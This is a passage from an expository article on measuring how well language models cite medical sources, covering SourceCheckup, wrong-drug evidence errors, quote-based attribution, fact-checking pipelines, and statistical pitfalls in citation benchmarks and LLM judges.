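The verdict depends on how the answer describes the patients. If it had said "adults with high cholesterol", the statement about heart attacks would be partly supported, since the trial covers some adults. If it had said "middle-aged men", the statement would be supported apart from the loose wording of the outcome. The trial has no data on women, so it neither supports nor contradicts the original answer. The statement may well be true, and a trial that enrolled women could support it.

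Models make this kind of mistake in practice. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) gives an example in which a model offered a study of ulcerative colitis for a question about Crohn's disease. Both are inflammatory bowel diseases, so a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

### SourceCheckup

SourceCheckup is the best-known large test of whether sources support medical statements. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which automates much of the procedure above.

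The researchers took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website (written for patients), UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and Reddit's AskDocs forum. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, 1,200 in total. In January 2024, the researchers put every question to five models and asked for a short answer with a list of sources. Only GPT-4 with Bing could search the web.

GPT-4 then split each answer into statements. For example, it divided a sentence about a genetic iron disorder into one statement about the 28.4% of men who develop related disease and another about the 1.2% of women. Software downloaded the text behind each link, and GPT-4 judged whether each source supported each statement in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it.

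Wu and colleagues paired every statement with every source because they often couldn't tell which source was meant to support which statement. Some models put a link after each sentence, while others listed all the links at the end. The rule is lenient, since a statement with an irrelevant link beside it still passes if a different link supports it.

They report three measures:

- link validity, the share of links that open a page with text
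- statement-level support, the share of statements that at least one source supports
- response-level support, the share of answers in which every statement has support

| Model, January 2024 | Valid links | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, no search | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1, no search | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
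| Mistral Medium, no search | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro, no search | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

These models are long obsolete, but the table shows that a working link is a poor test of whether a source supports a claim. Without search, between 41% and 69% of links were valid. Of the valid links, 44% of those from GPT-4 and about two thirds of those from the other three models without search supported no statement in the answer. With search, only 4% of valid links supported no statement.

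About 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with search were unsupported, but this figure includes every statement in answers that had no source. More than 20% of the answers had none, although the prompt asked for one. If those answers were of average length, they contained roughly two thirds of the unsupported statements, and about 87% of the statements in the other answers had support (69.4 ÷ 0.8). The remaining third of the unsupported statements would then have had sources that failed to support them. These are more dangerous, because a user would notice a missing source at once.

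Support also varied with the kind of question. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues point out that a single page often answers a Mayo Clinic question, while a Reddit question may need several sources and may start from a false premise.

### The doctors' check and the paywall figures

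Three doctors independently judged 284 of the pairs from GPT-4 without search. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of individual doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with one another, which was 85% of the time on average. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, but this doesn't show that it was better than a doctor, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual.

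Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with search that the checker had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. The checker therefore raised few false alarms, although this sample can't show how many unsupported statements it missed.

Paywalls could lead the checker to reject sound citations, as reading only abstracts can. But Wu and colleagues found that few valid links led to paywalled sites: 3.4% for GPT-4 with search, 7.1% for GPT-4 without it, and between 4.1% and 4.8% for the other models. Even if the checker had wrongly rejected every paywalled source, most of the unsupported statements would remain. The paywall count leaves out free pages that show only an abstract.

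The paywall figures are also low because the models often cited the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health, which were among the top sources for all five models. Someone who needs the original study behind a clinical claim would cite subscription journals much more often, and a checker without access to those journals would make more mistakes.

### The 2025 version

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Communications*) presents a revised test covering seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and sources sometimes contradicted the statements. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

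Those two figures are almost the same as for GPT-4 with search a year earlier. The questions changed between the versions, so performance may still have improved, but a newer model with search clearly hadn't solved the problem by then. Both versions measure only whether a source backs a statement, so a false statement can pass if an unreliable website repeats it.

### Evidence about the wrong drug

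A model with search usually gives a real source, but may attach it to a claim that the source doesn't support. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may be mixing what it retrieved with what it learned in training, in which case the reference supports only the retrieved part of the sentence.

Some answers present evidence about one drug or disease as evidence about another, and most automatic checks miss this error. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a preprint from the medical AI company Lunit, studies such answers. Suppose a user asks about a newly approved migraine drug, and the search returns a trial of erenumab, an older drug. The model writes that the new drug reduced the number of migraine days each month, gives the trial's exact figures and cites the trial. The paper is real and the figures are in it, but they describe erenumab.

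A checker that checks only whether the figures appear in the source will pass this answer. The error is easiest to miss when the source calls the drug "the treatment" or "the study drug", because the passage then contains no conflicting name.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models under controlled conditions that they varied to provoke the error. At the most difficult settings, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Ordinary users would see far fewer such errors than this stress test produced. Models with extra medical training reached rates of up to 86.7%, so one of them apparently had the worst result. The researchers conclude that medical specialization makes the problem worse.

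They also removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The wrong-drug errors disappeared, but the models still did not decline to answer. In every remaining failure, the model invented an answer that no source supported. Cleaning up the search results would therefore not be enough, because a model also has to recognize when it has no evidence about the drug.

A more realistic estimate comes from a retrieval system already in use, where 7.8% of answers across 740 drug-disease pairs contained the error. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs have few papers, so a search is more likely to return mostly papers on older, related drugs. Doctors may also know the least about new drugs and be most inclined to look them up.

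Caruzzo and colleagues propose checking separately whether the cited evidence applies to the drug or disease in the question. This check found 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A person can do the same by finding where the paper names the drug, instead of relying on the sentence with the number.

### Attaching an exact quote to each claim

A reader can check a claim much faster if the answer includes the passage that is supposed to support it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether 14 models could supply such passages. They used four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had a model write 222 questions that the guidelines answer. For each question, every model received the same retrieved sections and had to follow each clinical claim with a short word-for-word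 quote from one of them.

Software first checked that each claim had a quote and that the quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. An LLM judge then received only the question, the claim and its quotes, and gave one of the four verdicts described above. On a sample of 70 cases, its verdicts agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

The table gives results for nine of the models. The last column also counts claims for which a second search of the sections the model had read found the missing evidence.

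| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
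| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the models could copy text accurately, but had more trouble choosing enough of it to support the whole claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quote covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose but not the 12th week, so a reader couldn't tell from the quote whether the timing came from the guideline or from the model.

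The last column suggests that the evidence was usually somewhere in what the model had read. Claude Opus 5 rises from 37% to 85%, so most of its shortfall came from quotes that were too short, and only a minority of its claims lacked a basis in the guidelines. It did worse than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length, though its sentences were longer, which gave each quote more to support. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require that the quotes support every point of the claim, most models improved, but a gap remained.

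They also classified what was wrong with the claims that fell short. Their counts for all 14 models add up to 3,145 such claims out of the 7,049 with an exact quote.

| Fault | Claims | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| The claim adds something the quote doesn't contain | 2,725 | 87% |
| The claim is stronger than the quote, such as "must" for "should" | 293 | 9% |
| The claim covers more patients than the quote | 115 | 4% |
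| The claim turns an association into a cause | 12 | under 1% |

Fewer than 2% of claims with a quote therefore covered too many patients. That is encouraging, but the models were working from guidelines that answered the questions, and guidelines usually state which patients a recommendation applies to. A model searching millions of papers will often find only a study of similar patients, as in the pravastatin example.

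### What a matching quote does not prove

An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they support every part of the claim. The words may also mean something different in context. For example, the sentence before the quote may limit it to patients with diabetes, or the one after it may give an exception. Zhang and colleagues' software also accepted quotes with an ellipsis in the middle, and the omitted words could in principle include an important qualification. The reader should therefore read the whole paragraph in the source.

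Zhang and colleagues emphasize that a claim may still be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe to act on even when its source fully supports it. A claim can perfectly match a quote from a guideline that is out of date, for example. A claim can also be true even though the quote given for it doesn't support it.

A quote also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts an automated checker to give two separate scores, one for how directly a passage supports the claim and one for how strongly the evidence as a whole justifies it. A small trial might score high on the first and low on the second. The paper's full title indicates that it is about checkers that give too much credit to evidence from the same trial. Three papers can each contain a matching quote but all report on the same group of patients.

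### Checking an answer fact by fact

Another approach is to let software carry out the whole procedure after the model has written its answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built such a system around GPT-4o and a collection of cancer guidelines. It works in five steps:

1. The model searches the guidelines and writes an answer.
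2. It splits the answer into "atomic facts", the smallest statements that make sense alone. The typical answer contained seven.
3. For each fact, it retrieves the seven most similar passages and marks the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the answer with the corrected facts.

The system found more errors and raised fewer false alarms when step 3 ran a new search for each fact than when it reused passages from the first search. MedCite's second search for each statement helped for much the same reason.

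Medical experts reviewed the results for 215 questions. Vladika and colleagues used the first set, on prostate cancer, to tune the system.

| Question set | Wrong facts that the system caught | Flagged facts that were really wrong | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, for tuning (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
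| Real hospital cancer cases (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On questions it hadn't been tuned on, the system missed about half of the wrong facts, so the abstract's figure of an 80% hallucination detection rate is misleading. The nearest figure in the results is the 78% in the first row, which covers wrong facts of every kind. The system caught 50% of hallucinations in the tuning set, 38% in the second set and 25% in the hospital cases. These percentages are based on very few errors. In the second set, 2% of 404 facts were hallucinations, so 38% probably means three out of eight.

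The system was still useful for the hospital cases, where it improved half of the answers. These were the hardest questions, and their answers contained the most inaccuracies to correct. But when the system wrongly flagged a correct fact in this set, the rewriting made the fact false 17% of the time.

Changing the prompt can reduce missed errors but increase false alarms, or the reverse. With no worked examples in the prompt, 95% of the facts the system flagged were wrong, but it caught only 44% of the errors. With four examples, it caught 78% of the errors, but only 61% of the flagged facts were wrong. Vladika and colleagues preferred to catch more errors, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. Someone who has to investigate every flag by hand might prefer fewer false alarms.

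Such a system checks facts against the guidelines, not the reference that the model originally gave, so it can confirm a statement that the cited paper doesn't support. A checker also has to require support in the source, because a statement that the source never mentions doesn't conflict with it. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of model-written trial summaries, unsupported claims were the most common fault and the hardest to catch with software that tests whether one text follows from or conflicts with another.

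### A method that mostly catches wrong PubMed numbers

Yesil Science's news report *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) describes a check with much better results, from a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on, and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude and 29.6% for Gemini.

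They then tested chain-of-verification on 270 references that experts had already judged. In the usual form of this method, a model writes questions to check a draft for errors, answers them separately and revises the draft. The method flagged 60 of the 62 problematic references and correctly passed 98.6% of the other 208, so it wrongly flagged about three.

Yesil Science describes the problem as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but 77% of the errors were "misattributions", which the report defines as a valid PubMed number that leads to a different article. A reference with the right title and the wrong number would fit that definition even if the paper supported the claim. The method is promising for checking a reference's details, but its 96.8% detection rate shouldn't be read as the rate at which it catches unsupported claims.

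### Quotation errors in human writing

Human authors also cite papers that don't support what they write. Researchers call this a quotation error, where a "quotation" is any statement with a reference, even if it doesn't use the source's words. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that about 25% of quotations contained an error. About 12% contained a major one, such as a source that fails to support the statement or contradicts it. In their update of 46 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), they estimated that about 17% of quotations contained an error, roughly half of them major, and found no clear improvement over time.

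That 17% and the 30% of unsupported statements from GPT-4o with search count different things. The human studies check only statements that have a reference, while SourceCheckup counts every medical statement in an answer, including those in answers without a source. Without the answers that lack a source, the 2024 figure for GPT-4 with search falls to about 13% by the rough calculation above, which is below the human rate.

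Other differences favour the models. SourceCheckup accepts support from any source in the answer, while the studies of journal articles check the reference attached to the statement. A patient information page can answer many of SourceCheckup's questions, whereas journal articles make narrower claims, and the 17% figure for journal articles includes minor errors that SourceCheckup might pass. Journal articles, unlike a chatbot's answers, have been through co-authors, reviewers and editors. A fair comparison would need the same raters to check passages by doctors and by models on the same topics, without knowing which had written them.

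## Designing and reading a test of citation accuracy

### Choosing the claims

A test needs claims that an expert could trace to a source, but software that extracts claims from published papers often picks ones that nobody could trace. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) read 50 excerpts from each of four datasets built this way. Each excerpt has a missing citation, and the system being tested has to name the cited paper. On average, only 21% of the excerpts were usable. Another 36.5% fitted several papers equally well, 28.5% made no claim that a source could support (for example, they only said that settings were copied from another paper), and 14% gave away the answer by naming the authors or the method.

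For their own test, Press and colleagues chose excerpts by hand and then dropped 124 whose source GPT-4o could name from memory. The remaining 130 are a hard test of search, but they can't be used to compare GPT-4o's memory fairly with another model's, because GPT-4o is bound to score close to zero on them. Experts who had two minutes per excerpt found the cited paper 69.7% of the time. A human score like this is useful because some of a model's shortfall may be due to the questions rather than the model's ability.

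Filtering can also make a test too easy. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, kept a passage only if a simple search on its own words returned the target paper among the first 20 results. This guarantees that a search can find every target, which isn't true of the claims users bring. Their baseline, which searched for a passage's first eight meaningful words and submitted the top result, found the target for 26% of 143 biomedical passages, compared with 54% for the small model they had trained for the task.

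A model's score also depends on the mix of sources in the test. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of GPT-5.0's references to journal articles were fully correct, compared with 36% of its references to books. The same model would therefore score lower on a test with many textbook claims.

### One target paper or any supporting source

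CPC-Bench accepts only the paper that the physician cited. This rule is easy to apply and objective, because nobody has to decide whether a different paper supports the claim. It is also the right rule if the aim is to credit whoever introduced an idea. But it marks a model's answer wrong even when the model finds equally good evidence in another paper. CaBot failed to find the cited paper for 46% of claims. If it returned an equally good paper for a fifth of those claims, counting them as correct would raise its accuracy from 54% to about 63% (54 + 0.2 × 46).

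*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the ATTRICITE group, shows how realistic that is. The group ran search systems on the CiteME excerpts and asked computer science graduate students whether each suggested paper supported the excerpt at least as strongly as the original citation did. The last column shows the share of apparent misses that would count as successes by the students' judgments.

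| System and model | Named the target | Named a paper that people accepted | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteGuard, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2% | 48.4% | 22% |
| CiteAgent, GPT-4o | 35.4% | 50.5% | 23% |
| CiteGuard, GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% | 32% |
| CiteGuard, Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% | 28% |
| CiteGuard, Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% | 30% |
| CiteGuard, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% | 11% |

A fifth therefore seems a reasonable guess. It could be low for medicine, since Press and colleagues chose excerpts that only one paper seemed to fit. One excerpt cites a 1988 paper for behavioural cloning (training a program to imitate recorded actions). CiteGuard suggested a 2001 paper on the same method, and the students considered both relevant.

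The last column is approximate. The target scores are averages of five runs, while the students judged a single run. The students' percentages also can't be based on all 130 excerpts, since 50.5% of 130 is 65.65, which isn't a whole number, so they probably judged a sample. The annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The scoring rule can also change the ranking. DeepSeek-R1's eight-point lead over Kimi-K2 disappears when other good papers also earn credit. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect inside long documents, where several passages may state the same fact. When they gave credit for equivalent passages, 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 systems reversed, and one model rose from 20th place to 4th.

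Some biomedical tests do not use a single target reference for each claim. According to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), systems in the TREC BioGen contest must attach supporting documents to each statement, and in the 2025 edition they must also find documents that contradict a claim. Tests of this kind need far more expert judgment than tests with a single target.

A less time-consuming compromise is to check automatically whether the model found the target paper and have experts grade a random sample of the misses. CaBot missed about 303 of its 659 claims. If experts graded 100 of those and found a good paper for 20, the estimated accuracy would be 63%, and grading only a sample would add about four points of uncertainty either way. Each miss comes with ten suggestions, so experts might still have to read 1,000 papers, but the share of misses with a good alternative could also be well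 above a fifth.

A test of fabrication needs a clear rule for how to classify real works that are hard to find. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* put works that exist outside PubMed in a separate category, whereas Bernstein and colleagues' orthopaedic study counted them as fabricated.

### What to divide by

Suppose a tester asks two models for one reference for each of the same 100 claims. Model A always answers, and Model B declines half the time.

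| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| References given | 100 | 50 |
| Right paper | 60 | 45 |
| Real but wrong paper | 25 | 3 |
| Fabricated reference | 15 | 2 |
| Accuracy per claim | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy per reference given | 60% | 90% |
| Fabrication rate | 15% | 4% |

Accuracy per claim suits someone who will check every reference, such as a librarian drawing up a first list. Model A gives that person 15 more correct papers and 35 more wrong references to discard. Accuracy per reference suits someone who has time to check only a few. The fabrication rate suits an editor who wants to keep nonexistent works out of a journal, but it doesn't count real papers that don't support the claim. Model A gives more of those than it does fabricated references.

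Kalai and colleagues propose penalty scoring, which can combine these results. With a penalty of p for each wrong reference, Model A scores 60 − 40p and Model B scores 45 − 5p. The scores are equal when p is about 0.43, so Model B is better for anyone who thinks a wrong reference does at least half as much harm as a right one does good.

Model B may have scored 90% only because it answered the easy claims. A fair report would also give Model A's accuracy on the 50 claims that Model B answered. If Model A also got 45 of them right, Model B's only advantage would be that it declined the others.

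Technical failures can distort results in the same way. In the ATTRICITE study, Claude Haiku 4.5 found the target for 98 of 299 passages, or 33%, the lowest score of any model. But 154 of its attempts ended in an error, and it found the target in 68% of the 145 it completed. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 72% on all the passages. Choi and colleagues sensibly leave Claude out of their main comparisons.

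### Language models as graders

An LLM judge makes two kinds of mistake, and both affect the score. Its sensitivity is the share of right references that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong ones that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the judge's score and the true accuracy:

judge's score = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

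In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It would give a model with a true accuracy of 54% a score of 62%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%. The judge overrates the weaker model, underrates the stronger one and shrinks the gap between them from 36 points to 22. Solving the equation for accuracy corrects the error:

accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

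The correction requires people to grade some of the answers too. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 human-graded answers can narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 points, but that figure is for a judge's score of 30%, which their formula corrects to an accuracy of zero. By the same formula, a model with a true accuracy of 54% would need about 600 graded answers. About 90 would be enough with a judge that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of reference.

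Judges of citations can be much worse than the one in this example. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o, now outdated, decide whether the papers cited in CiteME supported their excerpts. It accepted no wrong papers, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the right ones when given abstracts and 36% to 38% when given full texts. For example, it rejected a paper called "The IM Algorithm: A variational approach to Information Maximization" as the source for a technique called "Variational Information Maximization".

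A judge may also grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. It reported sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. As the judge, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Applying the same correction for judge error to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction, so researchers need human grades for each model they compare.

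The validation also has to cover the task the judge will be used for. For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues checked their judge on 1,467 lists of diagnoses and 112 scores for testing plans, but report no check on references. SourceCheckup's judge did about as well as doctors at deciding whether a source supports a statement, but that is a different task. A single agreement figure can mislead, because if 90% of references are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) avoids this by reporting results for supported and unsupported citations separately.

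Many medical studies do not report checks on their graders. In Zhao and colleagues' review of 157 studies of retrieval in health care, 41 studies used an LLM judge, and only 15 of those reported any step to control its biases. Human graders were used in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the graders agreed.

A test with a single target often doesn't need a judge. For ATTRICITE, software compared database identifiers first and used titles only when the identifiers were inconclusive.

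### Sampling error

A test uses a sample of all the claims it could have included, so its score has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this for every score. For a share p of n independent claims, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way for the 659 claims in CPC-Bench, but about 13 points for a decade with only 60 target papers. The difference in accuracy between two such decades has a margin of about 18 points, so a fall from 55% to 40% could easily be due to chance. A chart of accuracy by publication date is therefore hard to interpret without the number of papers in each period.

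The formula is too optimistic for references from the same answer, because they tend to be good or bad together. They share a topic, and the model may be more accurate on some topics than on others. The model also writes each reference as a continuation of those before it, and if it searched, they may all depend on the same search results.

In Seifi and Seyfi's neurocritical care test, Grok-4 fabricated half of its 100 references. Treating the references as independent gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points. But they came from ten answers, with between zero and nine fabrications each, and treating each answer as one observation gives a margin of about 20 points. The 100 references therefore provide about as much information as 23 independent ones.

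CPC-Bench has a milder form of the same problem. Its 659 claims come from a fifth of the 937 cases, or about 3.5 per case. The published interval of 50% to 58% treats the claims as independent, so a correct interval would probably be somewhat wider. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

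### Comparing two models

A model can also give different answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In a single run on CiteME, DeepSeek-R1 beat Kimi-K2 by 19 points, with an interval of 9 to 28. Over five runs, the average gap was 8 points, just below that interval.

Repeating the test on the same claims reduces this noise but doesn't measure how the model would do on other claims. ATTRICITE scored 59.8% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three runs, but with 299 passages, the choice of passages alone gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

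Miller advises giving both models the same claims and analysing the difference on each one. Suppose two models score 54% and 49% on the same 659 claims. If a researcher treats the scores as independent samples, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of 5.4 points and could be due to chance. If the models tend to succeed on the same claims, with a correlation of 0.5, a paired analysis reduces the margin to 3.8 points and the gap is statistically significant. The paired analysis requires only the two models' results for each claim.

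### Leaked answers, live search and changing models

A model's training data may include the test's answers, as Buckley and colleagues acknowledge for CPC-Bench. A good way to avoid this in a test of memory is to use passages published after the training cutoff that cite papers published before it. The training data can then include the cited paper without including the sentence that cites it. ATTRICITE's test passages come from 2025 publications, and their target papers don't appear in the group's 2024 training and validation data, but the underlying model may still have been trained on them.

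Search can also leak the answers, because a system can find the article that a passage came from and read its reference list. Buckley and colleagues removed the case reports from CaBot's search, and Choi and colleagues removed each passage's source article. On the open web, the answer may also be on many other pages. SciConBench, which tests whether AI agents can reach the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, blocks the review and other pages that reveal its conclusions. It also adds questions from new reviews every month and keeps a fixed core set so that researchers can compare models over time.

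Tests of consumer chatbots are harder to control. In the orthopaedic study of ChatGPT-5, Bernstein and colleagues didn't control whether the model used search and didn't know its exact version. They also asked all the questions about a guideline in one conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. The results describe what a paying user might have received in February and March 2026, but we can't tell from them how well the model recalls papers or how much search helped. By contrast, Seifi and Seyfi turned search off, used a separate session for each topic and collected everything on one day.

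Collecting answers over a short period matters because developers can change a model without changing its name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, gives the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends keeping transcripts where possible, so that others can interpret the results when the original version is no longer available.

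### What to report

A report of a citation test should state:

- **Model and date:** the exact version, the dates of use, and any known changes during the study.
- **Search setting:** whether search was off, on or optional, what it covered, and how many answers used it.
- **Scoring rule:** how the researchers chose the claims, how many suggestions each model could make, whether only one paper counted, and how well the grader did against experts on this task.
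- **Publication period:** the results for each period, with the number of target papers in it.
- **Refusals:** separate counts of right, real but wrong, fabricated, declined and failed answers, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of claims, answers and runs, with intervals that allow for related references and paired differences between models.
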